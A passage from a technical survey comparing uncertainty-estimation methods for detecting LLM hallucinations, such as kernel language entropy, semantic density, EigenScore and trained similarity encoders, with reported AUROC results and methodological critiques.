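The average gain was 0.09 for Llama and 0.04 for Falcon, with an error of 0.01 to 0.04 on each figure. Gains in AUARC were smaller, at most 0.08. The heat kernel had the higher AUROC in 72% of the 60 combinations, but this varied from 93% of the comparisons on instruction-tuned models to only 50% on base models. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that tuning makes token probabilities less reliable, which would hurt the version of semantic entropy that uses them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the heat kernel also beat discrete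 semantic entropy, which ignores those probabilities, in 90% of the comparisons on tuned models.

Sentence-length answers probably explain more. When Llama 2 70B answered a question about who introduced the geological principle of uniformitarianism, all the samples shown correctly named James Hutton. Some added that he was Scottish, and others added a date or a definition of the principle. Each extra detail broke two-way entailment, so only two answers matched under semantic entropy. The kernel treated the rest as partly similar, so its uncertainty estimate was lower.

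Later comparisons by other groups mostly show smaller gains. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 300 questions from each of two datasets. Kernel language entropy did better in all four comparisons. On Natural Questions with Phi-4, AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.828, but the other three gains were between 0.003 and 0.015, too small to mean much with 300 questions.

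Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found no gain from the heat kernel alone. Averaged over five datasets, it matched discrete semantic entropy on two of six models and scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the other four. A mixture of the heat kernel and the semantic-entropy kernel, which needs token probabilities, scored about 0.01 higher than ordinary semantic entropy on every model. They asked for the briefest possible answers, whereas Nikitin and colleagues asked for full sentences. Brief answers leave little room for the partial agreement that the kernel is designed to measure, so the two sets of results are compatible. On this evidence, the kernel improves detection for full sentences from tuned models but makes a negligible difference for answers of a few words.

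The kernel does not require an NLI model. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) computes the same heat kernel from distances between sentence embeddings. Over 30 settings, the method's AUROC roughly matched that of semantic entropy.

### Semantic nearest neighbor entropy

Nguyen and colleagues started from the same weakness of hard clusters, which is that longer answers tend to end up in clusters of their own. On SQuAD, the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of clusters. If all ten samples form separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, whether the samples are near-paraphrases or unrelated. This can begin with fairly short answers. Llama 3.1 8B's averaged 4.1 words on the question-answering datasets, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B.

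Their alternative, *semantic nearest neighbor entropy*, does no clustering:

$$r_i = \sum_j e^{f(s_i, s_j)/\tau}, \qquad U = -\frac{\log r_1 + \dots + \log r_n}{n},$$

where $f$ is the similarity function and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest answers dominate. The sum $r_i$ is large if answer $i$ has close neighbours, and the minus sign turns this into a low uncertainty. Because of the exponential, a close match counts for more than several distant ones, which limits the influence of a single odd answer. With $\tau = 1$ and an ideal similarity function, five unanimous answers score −2.61, the Canberra–Sydney split scores −2.24 and five different answers score −1.90. The values are negative, but their order is right. This score, too, reproduces discrete semantic entropy if $f$ takes one constant value within clusters and minus infinity between them.

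Nguyen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from six models. The AUROCs, averaged over the five datasets, were:

| Model | Discrete semantic entropy | Deg | Nearest neighbor entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

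The gain over semantic entropy is small, at 0.01 to 0.04 in AUROC and 0.01 to 0.03 in AUARC, but it appears for every model. It is largest for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini, whose longer answers motivated the method.

On other tasks the gains were sometimes much larger, but Nguyen and colleagues report them for only one model, Phi-3-mini. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio and scored the quality of each output with BERTScore, which compares texts using the embeddings of their words. On two summarisation datasets, one of news articles and one of email subject lines, the ratio rose from 0.36 for semantic entropy to 0.64. On translation from German and French into English, it rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

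The default similarity function is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and the labels for the question-answering datasets also came from word overlap. A score and a label that share a flaw can inflate AUROC, as Santilli and colleagues showed, so the method may deserve less credit for its results on these datasets. In summarisation, the advantage does not depend entirely on ROUGE-L. With an NLI model as the similarity function, the ratio was 0.57, still far above semantic entropy but about level with the heat kernel's 0.56.

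The second complication is that the formula may matter little. When $\tau$ is large, it ranks questions by their average similarity, as Deg does. But for Phi-3-mini the AUROC barely changed, from 0.838 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.834 at $\tau = 100$. Lexical similarity, an older baseline that also averages ROUGE-L over pairs of answers, scored only 0.75. If ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 in both methods, they should be almost identical at $\tau = 100$. Something other than the nearest-neighbour idea, such as how the two implementations compute or scale the overlap, must account for most of the gap between them.

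### Semantic density

*Semantic density*, which Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, proposed, is a confidence score. It treats the sampled answers as points in a space of meanings and estimates how much probability lies near the target answer $s_*$:

$$SD(s_*) = \frac{\sum_i p(s_i)\, k(s_*, s_i)}{\sum_i p(s_i)}, \qquad k = p_{\text{entail}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Here $p(s_i)$ is the length-corrected probability of sample $i$. The kernel $k$, computed from the NLI model's probabilities, is 1 for equivalent answers, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones. With the corrected probabilities from the earlier example (0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 for Canberra, 0.5 and 0.5 for Sydney), a Canberra answer has a density of $2.5/3.5 \approx 0.71$ and a Sydney answer 0.29. Equal weights would give 0.6 and 0.4, which are the Deg confidence scores. Semantic density is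 therefore close to Deg confidence, but it weights the samples by probability and gives partial credit to unrelated pairs.

The weights require token probabilities, so the method cannot be used with models that do not provide them. A variant instead weights each answer by how often it occurs, but it needs many more samples, because an answer's frequency is a rough estimate of its probability.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven Llama and Mistral models, ranging in size from 7 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, on CoQA, TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions. Semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of the 28 model-dataset pairs. It beat semantic entropy in all 28, by an average of 0.15 and a range of 0.083 to 0.204. This is the largest and most consistent lead of any method here.

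Most of that lead reflects the task, because the experiment graded every distinct answer among the ten generated for a question, and semantic entropy gives all of them the same score. Deg is a fairer comparison, and the average lead over it was much smaller, at 0.035, and only 0.003 on Natural Questions. Semantic density lost in two cases, both to Deg, and Qiu and Miikkulainen attribute these losses to poorly calibrated token probabilities. They labeled answers as correct or incorrect using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, though semantic density stayed ahead when they varied the threshold.

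### Spectra of hidden states

The methods so far compare finished texts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare the model's own *hidden states*, the vectors that it computes while generating. For each of ten sampled answers, their program takes the vector at the last token from a layer halfway through the model. It subtracts each vector's mean entry, collects the vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z$, and computes

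$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{n} \log \det(Z^\top Z + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \log \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix inside the determinant and $\alpha = 0.001$ prevents the logarithm of zero. Answers with similar meanings should have nearly parallel vectors, which leave most eigenvalues close to zero and make the score strongly negative. If the vectors followed a bell-shaped distribution, the log-determinant would measure its entropy, up to scaling and a constant. Geometrically, $\det(Z^\top Z)$ is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span, an idea that volume scores apply to sentence embeddings.

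If hidden states were ideal, answers naming the same city would have identical unit vectors, and answers naming different cities would have vectors at right angles. Five unanimous answers would then have an EigenScore of −5.20, a four-to-one split −3.87, the Canberra–Sydney split −3.79 and five different answers about 0. The number of distinct meanings affects the score far more than how evenly the answers divide among them, so EigenScore behaves more like EigV than like an entropy over clusters.

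Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme activations make a model overconfident and therefore consistently wrong, so they add *feature clipping*, which cuts off the most extreme 0.2% of activations at each end. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012. Their test does not show whether the improvement came from detecting consistent errors.

With LLaMA 7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 on CoQA and 0.815 on SQuAD, compared with 0.748 and 0.749 for lexical similarity. On TriviaQA, where answers are one or two words, the two methods performed about equally, and plain perplexity beat both. Results for LLaMA 13B and OPT were similar. The main comparison omits semantic entropy, which matters because lexical similarity is a weak baseline.

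Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, supply the missing comparison on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions. The average AUROCs were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.755 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.777 |

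The paper's own score, *effective rank*, takes the singular values of $Z$ (the square roots of the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$), rescales them to add up to 1, and raises $e$ to the power of their entropy. The result can be read as the number of distinct meanings, and for the ideal Canberra–Sydney vectors it is 1.99. No average in the table differs from that of semantic entropy by more than 0.006, so neither hidden-state score detects errors noticeably better. Neither needs an NLI model, but both require access to the answering model's internal vectors, which rules out models available only through a vendor's interface. *D-Score* (2026) also uses hidden states, but from a single pass, so it needs no repeated samples.

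## How much depends on the model that judges similarity?

Using a different aggregator has mostly changed AUROC by a few hundredths. Hoche and colleagues argue that the similarity function matters more, because most papers borrow a model built for another task. They kept the aggregators the same, trained an encoder to compare answers, and reported much larger gains. Other groups have replaced NLI models with ordinary sentence encoders and seen little change.

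### What each similarity function measures and costs

The table lists the options and the number of times a second model must run to compare 20 sampled answers.

| Similarity function | What it measures | Model runs for 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Shared wording | None |
| NLI model | Whether one answer follows from the other | Up to 380 |
| Language model as judge | Whatever relation the prompt asks about | Up to 380 |
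| General sentence encoder | Closeness in topic and meaning | 20 |
| Hidden states of the answering model | Closeness of its internal vectors | None, if saved during generation |
| Purpose-trained encoder | Whether two answers state the same fact | 20 |

Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and an NLI model has to process each pair in both orders. An encoder needs only 20 runs, plus simple arithmetic to compare the vectors. As *HEDGE* points out, the computation NLI needs grows with the square of the number of answers, while the number of encoder runs grows in proportion. Semantic entropy compares each new answer with only one answer from each existing cluster, so it needs to compare 19 pairs if all 20 answers agree but all 190 if they all differ.

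Hoche and colleagues timed how long it takes to fill in the similarity matrix and compute a score for one question, excluding the time to generate the answers. This took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with an NLI model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with their encoder. An ordinary encoder also took 0.03 seconds, so the saving comes from encoding the answers separately, not from their encoder's special training.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes NLI output as graded and directional, and embedding similarity as continuous and symmetric. A matrix of cosine similarities is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it can be used directly in an entropy formula. But a symmetric score can't show that one answer entails another when the reverse isn't true.

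Word overlap takes almost no compute and is hard to beat on short answers. *Anchor and Check* first treated two answers as the same only if their text matched exactly after tidying, then repeated the experiment with a small NLI model. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the NLI model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. Nguyen and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter encoder that had ranked first on MTEB, a standard embedding benchmark. On summarisation and translation, it at best tied with ROUGE-L. However, overlap is a poor choice when answers repeat the wording of the question, as the sentences naming Canberra and Sydney do.

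### How ready-made models fail

Hoche and colleagues tested the usual similarity functions on pairs of answers to NQ-Open questions, choosing pairs whose relation they already knew.

For the general encoder, they took a correct answer and had a language model change only the key fact. For example, it replaced Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859". For hidden states, they looked for a right and a wrong answer that ended in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". For the NLI model, they paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest. In a further test, they paired a correct sentence with the dataset's reference answer, which was just a name. The last column of the table gives the similarity from their own encoder after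 training.

| Pair | True relation | Similarity function | Mean similarity | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, one fact changed | Contradictory | General encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same ending, different fact | Contradictory | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Equivalent | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare name | Equivalent | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

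The paper gives 1,000 pairs for each test, but its appendix reports that only 491 questions supplied a suitable pair for the hidden-state test.

The general encoder gave contradictory answers a cosine of 0.91, but it averaged only 0.36 on equivalent answers when one was a sentence and the other a bare name. It therefore rated these equivalent answers as far less alike than the contradictory ones, and an aggregator cannot correct that error.

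When a long answer adds a detail such as a publication date, it entails the short answer but not the reverse, so even a perfect NLI model would give the pair an average of 0.5. A sentence and a bare name that give the same answer should score close to 1. The measured values of 0.29 and 0.27 are well below both, so the NLI model was making mistakes as well as applying a strict definition. But pairing the shortest answer with the longest selects the hardest cases, and Hoche and colleagues did not report NLI scores for contradictory pairs, where a low score would be right. Their tests show that the NLI model splits equivalent answers too often, but not how well it separates equivalent pairs from contradictory ones.

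Their own encoder gets all four tests in the right order, but by a narrow margin. Its average similarity for a sentence and a bare name (0.57) is only 0.12 above its average for sentences that contradict each other (0.45). Its training questions also came from NQ-Open, although from a different part of the dataset.

### Training an encoder on right and wrong answers

The encoder takes the question and one answer, joined into a single text. It averages its final-layer vectors over all the tokens and rescales the result to length 1, giving a vector $\phi$. The similarity of answers $i$ and $j$ is the cosine $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j$.

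Training uses *triplets*: an anchor, which is a correct answer; a positive, which is another correct answer to the same question; and a negative, which is a wrong answer to that question. The *triplet loss* for each is

$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\; \phi_a \cdot \phi_- \, - \, \phi_a \cdot \phi_+ \, + \, 0.2\right),$$

where $\phi_a$, $\phi_+$ and $\phi_-$ are the vectors of the anchor, positive and negative. Take "Canberra." as the anchor, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." as the positive and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." as the negative. If the anchor's similarity is 0.6 to the positive and 0.7 to the negative, the loss is 0.3. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, which reaches zero once the positive is closer than the negative by at least 0.2.

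To collect triplets, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared every answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one. They never used two wrong answers as a matching pair, because answers can be wrong in different ways. They started from sentence-t5-large, a general-purpose encoder, so comparing it before and after training isolates the effect of the triplets.

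The choice of negatives made the most difference. These are the mean AUROCs for a score that takes the von Neumann entropy of the cosine matrix, divided by the number of answers:

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Matching pairs only | 0.650 |
| Negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| Negatives from the same question | 0.759 |

The encoder can separate answers to different questions by topic alone. A wrong answer to the same question usually shares the topic and much of the wording, so the encoder has to rely on the words that carry the fact. A check of 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions also supports this explanation. The token with the longest vector, and so the most influence on the average, fell inside the correct name or phrase 72% of the time, compared with an expected 3.9% for a token chosen at random.

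Including the question helped less. When Hoche and colleagues removed it from both training and testing, the mean AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742. It fell on every dataset, by between 0.006 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.026 on ADVQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions about images. The choice of starting encoder mattered even less. After the same training, six encoders scored between 0.750 and 0.759.

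### Gains in 120 of 126 comparisons

Hoche and colleagues tested three text models and three models that also take images, each on three datasets, which gives 18 combinations. None of the six models had supplied training answers, and none of the six datasets had supplied training questions. The AUROCs, averaged over the 18 combinations, were:

| Score | Published version | With the trained encoder |
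|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the cosine matrix, hidden states | 0.635 | 0.759 |
| Entropy of the cosine matrix, general encoder | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The trained encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons, which covered seven scores in each of 18 combinations. Token entropy differs from the other scores because it averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer instead of comparing answers. For this score, the encoder only determines how much weight each token gets.

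Three of the six failures occurred with token entropy on HotpotQA, where all three text models did worse. The other three occurred with kernel language entropy on ADVQA, for both kernels with llava and the Matérn kernel with idefics2. Those three losses were small, between 0.007 and 0.028. The success rate is weaker evidence than it would be from 126 separate tests, because the scores share the same sampled answers and correctness labels.

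The size of the gain depends heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, NLI | Semantic entropy, trained encoder | Heat kernel, NLI | Heat kernel, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| OKVQA | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.678 | 0.763 |
| VizWiz | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.690 | 0.732 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.855 |
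| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.555 | 0.739 |

On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, semantic entropy with an NLI model performed close to chance, and replacing that model with the trained encoder raised its score by more than 0.2. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 0.050 for semantic entropy and 0.045 for the heat kernel. These gains are still useful, but the gain for semantic entropy is less than half of its average across all six datasets.

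The aggregator also matters. With the NLI model, moving from semantic entropy to the heat kernel raised the mean AUROC by 0.067, almost as much as the 0.079 that the heat kernel gained from the new encoder. With the trained encoder, the gap between the two aggregators shrank to 0.030, and some of that gap came from the cut-off used to form clusters. Hoche and colleagues merged any two answers with a similarity above 0.5. Discrete semantic entropy scored 0.656 with a cut-off of 0.3, 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7. They kept 0.5 because choosing the best value would have meant tuning on the test results. Any method that turns graded similarities into clusters needs a cut-off, and a bad choice can lower the AUROC more than a bad aggregator.

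### Do the correctness labels give the encoder an unfair advantage?

The triplets come from correctness labels, so the encoder might have learned to place right answers close together and wrong answers far apart, even when the wrong answers agree with each other. Its scores would then partly reflect whether the answers are correct. Because AUROC measures how well a score predicts correctness, the improvement would be weak evidence that the encoder measures agreement better.

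Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input and never predicts one. The loss depends only on similarities between answers, so the encoder learns which answers are equivalent. In their example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" have a similarity of 0.975, and the same two sentences with Madrid have 0.980. They also used different judge models to label the training and test answers, so the encoder could not score better on the test by learning one judge's quirks.

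The example is weak evidence because it is one pair of short sentences with the same words in a different order, which most encoders would rate as similar. A better test would use many pairs of matching wrong answers that differ in length and wording, because the encoder was never trained to rate such pairs as similar.

The gains probably don't come from memorised facts, because there were only 1,720 training questions and the test datasets were entirely different. An effect of style is harder to rule out. If wrong answers tend to be vaguer or more hedged than right ones, an encoder could learn to place vague answers far from the rest, and this would carry over to new questions. It is unknown whether this happened.

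The method also needs more supervision than its description suggests. It requires reference answers to thousands of questions and a large model to apply them, although it requires no labels for whether two answers mean the same thing. Training on question-answering data helped the encoder a great deal, but Hoche and colleagues did not fine-tune an NLI model on the same triplets, so it is unknown whether an NLI model would have gained as much.

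### Ordinary encoders in place of NLI

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, proposed the simplest score of this kind. *Semantic embedding uncertainty* is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

$$U_{\text{SEU}} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. In the Australian example, four of the ten pairs name the same city, so an ideal encoder would give a score of 0.6. Deg gives 0.48 because it also counts each answer's similarity to itself. For a fixed number of answers, the two formulas rank questions identically, so this score is Deg with a different similarity function.

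Grewal and colleagues motivate the use of cosine similarity with pairs of equivalent answers that fail the test of two-way entailment. In one pair, one answer says that mitochondria "produce energy for the cells" and the other says that they provide "energy to cells in the body". The NLI model did not find entailment in both directions, but the cosine similarity was 0.974. Two other pairs had similarities of 0.893 and 0.927. Hoche and colleagues' contradictory pairs averaged 0.91, which is within the same range. They used a different encoder, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a high similarity between equivalent answers means little unless we also know how similar contradictory answers are.

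Grewal and colleagues tested three models of up to 8 billion parameters, with five brief answers per question, and found that their score matched or beat semantic entropy on all three datasets. On NQ-Open, they set each method's cut-off where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Their score then accepted 74% to 78% of the right answers, against 56% to 67% for semantic entropy. It also accepted more of the wrong answers, 22% to 33% against 17% to 23%. Part of the difference therefore comes from a more lenient cut-off, although for every model the gain in right answers was larger than the increase in wrong ones. The correctness labels came from ROUGE-L and share its weaknesses.

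They also built an *amortised* version, which avoids repeated sampling by doing extra training in advance. They fine-tuned each language model together with a small network that reads the model's internal state and predicts a probability distribution over the embedding of the whole answer. At each token the model writes, the program draws several vectors from this distribution and averages their cosine similarities. The score is one minus the median of these averages, with a correction for length. After training on TriviaQA, the amortised version beat a length-corrected token-probability score in all six combinations of model and dataset. It was generally less accurate than the version with five samples, though about as accurate with Mistral. It also needs access to the model's weights, so it is not a black-box method.

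*Embedding graph kernel entropy* (EGKE), the version of kernel language entropy by Sankalpana and colleagues, takes its edge weights from BGE, a general-purpose encoder that reads the question together with each answer. The weight between two answers is

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small bandwidth can compensate for an encoder that gives everything a high cosine. Suppose the embeddings have length 1, two paraphrases have a cosine of 0.99 and two contradictory answers have 0.91. With $\sigma = 0.7$ the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, but with $\sigma = 0.1$ they are 0.37 and 0.0001.

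In the experiments, a bandwidth of $\sigma = 0.1$ gave the best average for all six models. With this value, EGKE reached a mean AUROC of 0.793 over 30 combinations of model and dataset. It beat kernel language entropy with an NLI model (mean 0.766) in 24 of them. Semantic entropy averaged 0.792, about the same as EGKE. These comparisons depend on the bandwidth, since EGKE's average fell to about 0.77 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and to 0.75 at $\sigma = 0.7$. Sankalpana and colleagues chose the bandwidth using AUROC on the same settings that they report, and 0.1 was the smallest value they tried. The choice is unlikely to be luck, because the same value was best for every model. But a different encoder spreads its vectors differently and would probably need a new search on labelled questions.

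EGKE was weakest on the arithmetic problems in SVAMP, where it scored below semantic entropy for all six models. A likely reason is that an encoder places "12" and "13" close together, although only one can be right.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) returns to hard clusters. It encodes each answer together with its question using SimCSE, an encoder trained to bring sentences with similar meanings together. It then groups the embeddings with *K-medoids*, which chooses $K$ of the answers as centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. To choose $K$, the method rejects any grouping with a cluster that is too loose, then looks for clusters that are tight and far apart, and stops when further splitting brings little improvement. The final score is ordinary semantic entropy, computed from token probabilities. A user can inspect the central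 answer of each cluster and see how far the others lie from it.

The method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations, but its average was only slightly higher than semantic entropy's, at about 0.791 compared with 0.786. Each AUROC has an error of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also used labelled answers to tune two of the method's settings separately for every model and dataset, searching 450 pairs of values for the highest cross-validated AUROC. Semantic entropy was not tuned on labelled answers.

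Another weakness of the clustering rule is that its search starts at two clusters unless the answers' embeddings are practically identical. Five differently worded answers that all name Canberra would therefore be split into at least two clusters, giving them an entropy above zero. This matters little when most answers are a single word, but it would create false disagreement among full sentences.

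### Do general encoders match NLI models?

A comparison by an outside group helps, because researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own new method than into tuning its rivals. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods on four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The models reasoned step by step before answering and gave five sampled answers to each of 500 questions per dataset. Deg with an NLI model had a mean AUROC of 0.782 on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, compared with 0.765 for semantic embedding uncertainty, and scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both methods use the same aggregator, so the gap comes from the similarity function.

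Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can be close together in embedding space and still conflict on a name, date or quantity, and that entailment is closer to what matters. However, they used a small encoder, MiniLM, and gave it the answers without the question.

The table lists their results alongside those of the other experiments. Each row gives the mean AUROC for a general encoder, kernel language entropy with an NLI model, and semantic entropy with an NLI model.

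| Encoder | Question included | Encoder score | Kernel entropy, NLI | Semantic entropy, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 | No | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.610 |
| MiniLM | No | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| BGE | Yes | 0.793 | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| SimCSE | Yes | 0.791 | 0.766 | 0.786 |

A general encoder at least matched semantic entropy in all four experiments. Encoders that received the question did better than the graded NLI score, while those that did not matched it or did worse. But the last two rows are not independent, because the BGE and SimCSE papers evidently used the same sampled answers. They share three authors and report identical semantic-entropy results for two models. Both papers also tuned their encoder scores on labelled data. It is therefore hard to know how much of the advantage came from the question. When Hoche and colleagues added the question and changed nothing else, the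 gain was about 0.02.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found that a kernel score built on a small general encoder beat semantic entropy in almost all cases, and that cosine similarity worked about as well as other kernels. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic clusters with human ones. On two sets of answers, pairwise agreement with the human clusters was 0.85 and 0.89 for an NLI model, 0.84 and 0.80 for a language model as judge, and 0.82 and 0.79 for clusters of embeddings. The encoder reproduced human judgements slightly less well, but the gap is too small to make a large difference to a score that averages over many pairs.

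### Why the size of the effect varies between papers

The most striking disagreement is about how well semantic entropy itself performs. On TriviaQA, Hoche and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.577 (0.672 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.602 for Mistral-7B and 0.458 for Phi-3.5-mini). Sankalpana and colleagues measured between 0.771 and 0.803 on the same dataset for six older models. Wang and Zhang measured between 0.708 and 0.824 for newer ones, so the age of the models cannot explain Hoche and colleagues' lower scores.

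The prompts are a better explanation. Raveendran and colleagues told their models to answer "as briefly as possible" and gave five worked examples. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length because they wanted answers to vary naturally. Long answers tend to each form their own cluster, and if nearly all 20 answers to a question do so, most questions get almost the same entropy. Phi's right answers even tended to get higher uncertainty scores than its wrong ones, which could happen if a model adds more varied detail when it knows the subject.

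On this reading, the low baseline is a real failure of NLI clustering on long answers, which supports Hoche and colleagues' main argument. Their figures then apply less to a system that asks for brief answers, because it starts from an AUROC of nearly 0.8 on TriviaQA and has far less to gain from a new encoder.

Full sentences alone may not cause the problem, since Nikitin and colleagues also asked for them and semantic entropy still did far better on TriviaQA. The choice of NLI model may also contribute. Hoche and colleagues used a DeBERTa model trained on one collection of sentence pairs, while Wang and Zhang used a later version trained on several.

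Farquhar and colleagues had used a language model as the judge for sentence-length answers, but Hoche and colleagues did not test one. The trained encoder would need much less compute, but a capable language model might close some of the accuracy gap on long answers.

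## Does reducing the dimension of embeddings help?

A sentence encoder represents each answer with hundreds or thousands of numbers, far more than are needed to distinguish answers such as "Canberra" and "Sydney". Some detectors therefore compress the vectors before scoring them. In published results, moderate compression raised AUROC by at most 0.026, and severe compression lowered it. The effect also depends on the aggregator, because some aggregation formulas are much more sensitive than others to small differences in wording.

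### What PCA does to twenty answers

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) subtracts the average vector from every vector and finds the direction in which the results vary most. It then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Keeping the first $d$ directions reduces each vector to $d$ coordinates.

Twenty answers vary in at most 19 directions, even if their embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, just as two points always lie on a line and three in a plane. Fitting PCA to the 20 answers to one question and keeping 19 directions therefore only rotates the points, and every distance between them stays the same. Information can be lost only if PCA keeps fewer than 19 directions.

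A program can instead fit PCA once, to the answers from a whole dataset. The leading directions then mostly reflect differences between answers to different questions, such as topic, and may not include the direction that separates Canberra from Sydney. Keeping 20 directions is therefore a severe reduction when PCA is fitted to the whole dataset, although it removes nothing when PCA is fitted to only 20 answers.

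*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fits PCA separately for each question. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *CSS* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2024) do not state which vectors they fit PCA to.

| Method | What PCA compresses | Fitted to | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic volume | Answer vectors | Not stated | 1,536 to 20 |
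| Geometric volume | Answer vectors | Each question's answers | 1,536 to 15 |
| CSS | Products of two answer vectors | Not stated | 512 to 64 |

For semantic volume, Li, Yu and colleagues sampled only 15 answers to each SQuAD question. If they kept 20 directions, as they did for TriviaQA, those directions must have come from answers to more than one question.

### Semantic volume

*Semantic volume* treats the answer vectors as the edges of a parallelepiped, a box with slanted sides. If the vectors point in similar directions, the box is nearly flat and its volume is small. If the vectors have length 1 and form the columns of a matrix $V$, the squared volume is $\det(V^\top V)$, where the entries of $V^\top V$ are the cosine similarities between the answers.

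For two answers at an angle $\theta$, the box is a parallelogram, and

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\theta \\ \cos\theta & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta,$$

so its area is $\sin\theta$. Two answers with a cosine of 0.99 span an area of 0.14, and two with a cosine of 0.5 span 0.87.

The uncertainty score is the logarithm of the squared volume after PCA:

$$U = \log\det(\tilde V^\top \tilde V + \epsilon I),$$

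where $\tilde V$ contains the compressed vectors and $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$ prevents the logarithm of zero. Apart from scaling, this is the EigenScore formula applied to sentence embeddings instead of hidden states.

Li, Yu and colleagues connect the score to entropy as in EigenScore, by assuming that the vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In $d$ dimensions, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its entropy is

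$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\det\Sigma + d\log 2\pi + d\right).$$

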